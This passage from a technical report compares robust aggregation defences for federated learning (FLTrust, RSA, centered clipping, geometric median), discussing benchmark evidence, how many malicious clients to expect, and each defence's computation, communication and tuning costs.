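| FLTrust and geometric median | Zhang and colleagues | FLTrust more accurate in all eight settings |
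| Centered clipping and geometric median | Zhang and colleagues; Li, Ngai and Voigt | Order depends on the attack, data and model |
| RSA and geometric median | The original RSA paper; Dong | Similar on IID data; mixed results on heterogeneous data |

This evidence suggests that FLTrust with representative root data would do better than RSA against standard untargeted attacks. It doesn't show whether RSA or centered clipping would do better.

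Even the first conclusion is tentative, because Dong and the original RSA paper trained linear classifiers, while FLPoison used neural networks. Two rules can also reach similar average accuracy for different reasons, so a tie under one attack doesn't mean they would tie under another. RSA, for example, clearly did better than the geometric median when malicious clients copied an honest client's messages, because RSA limits each copy's influence separately.

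A direct test would have to let RSA clients keep their models between rounds and let centered clipping clients keep their momentum. The attack tailored to RSA should target parameters on which honest clients' votes are nearly split. None of these benchmarks includes such an attack.

### How many malicious clients to expect

Most of these tests make 20% or 25% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that such fractions are unrealistic for large deployments, because taking over many devices at once is expensive. They considered a fraction such as 0.01% more plausible, and concluded that simple defences with little overhead are enough at that level.

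This argument is partly right. If 0.01% of a million phones are malicious, that is 100 devices. When the server samples 100 phones per round, about 1% of rounds include a malicious one, and a malicious majority is practically impossible. But over 1,000 rounds, the attacker gets about ten chances to send an update. The plain average is therefore still unsafe, because one very long update can ruin or replace the model. Capping the length of each update removes that danger with little downside, since one client in a sample of 100 can then move the average by at most a hundredth of the cap.

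Cao and Gong, two of FLTrust's designers, replied that an attacker doesn't need to hijack real phones, because it can register fake clients using simulators or devices it already controls. Li, Ngai and Voigt call the question an open debate. With a million honest phones in the population, an attacker would need about 10,100 fake clients to make up 1% of the total. Whether that is feasible depends on how strictly the operator checks registrations.

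The argument for tiny fractions also doesn't apply to small groups of organisations. One compromised hospital among ten is already 10% of the clients.

A small fraction of malicious clients is safe only if the defence has suitable settings. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's tests on IID CIFAR-10 data, one malicious client among 20 seriously damaged centered clipping when it used noise, sign flipping or a long inner-product attack. A useful test therefore includes runs with a single malicious client, with the largest fraction the operator considers possible, and with a fraction in between.

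If the expected fraction of attackers is close to 0.01%, differences between the defences under heavy attack matter less than their accuracy without an attack and the resources they need to run. Zhang and colleagues object that studies with few attackers leave the effect of larger groups unclear, so results at low fractions should not be used to justify a defence where fake clients are easy to create.

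### What each defence costs

The resource requirements below are for the standard version of each method. Here $n$ is the number of clients in a round and $d$ is the number of model parameters.

| | RSA | Centered clipping | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server cost | One comparison per parameter and client, of order $nd$ | One distance per client and iteration, of order $nd$ | One similarity and length per client, of order $nd$, plus training on the root data |
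| Client cost | One gradient per round; stores its own model | Gradient and momentum update; stores its momentum | Same as FedAvg; stores nothing |
| Communication | A message after every batch; signs are enough for uploads | One full vector per round, usually after every batch | One full update per round, as in FedAvg |
| Data needed at the server | None | None | A small, clean and representative root dataset, 100 examples by default |
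| Knowledge needed | Typical size of honest gradients | Spread of honest vectors and a rough malicious share | Expected mix of the clients' data |
| Settings to tune | Penalty weight, norm and step size | Clipping radius, momentum, iterations and learning rate | Root data size and mix, and global learning rate |

Server computation is unlikely to be a reason to choose one of the three over another. For each, it grows in proportion to the number of clients, and Zhang and colleagues found centered clipping and FLTrust relatively quick. In their timing test on MNIST, DnC, which rivalled FLTrust in accuracy, took 735 times as long as the plain average.

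Communication can differ much more. A ResNet-18 vector takes about 45 megabytes, so a client that uploads one after every batch for 6,000 rounds sends about 270 gigabytes, while a client that trains locally and uploads 600 times sends about 27. An RSA client that sends only signs would upload about 8 gigabytes over the 6,000 rounds, but would still have to download about 270 gigabytes of server models.

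Tuning requires a training run for each combination of settings. Trying five clipping radii with three momentum values takes 15 runs, before any repeats with different seeds. FLTrust has fewer numerical settings, but the operator has to collect and check the root data.
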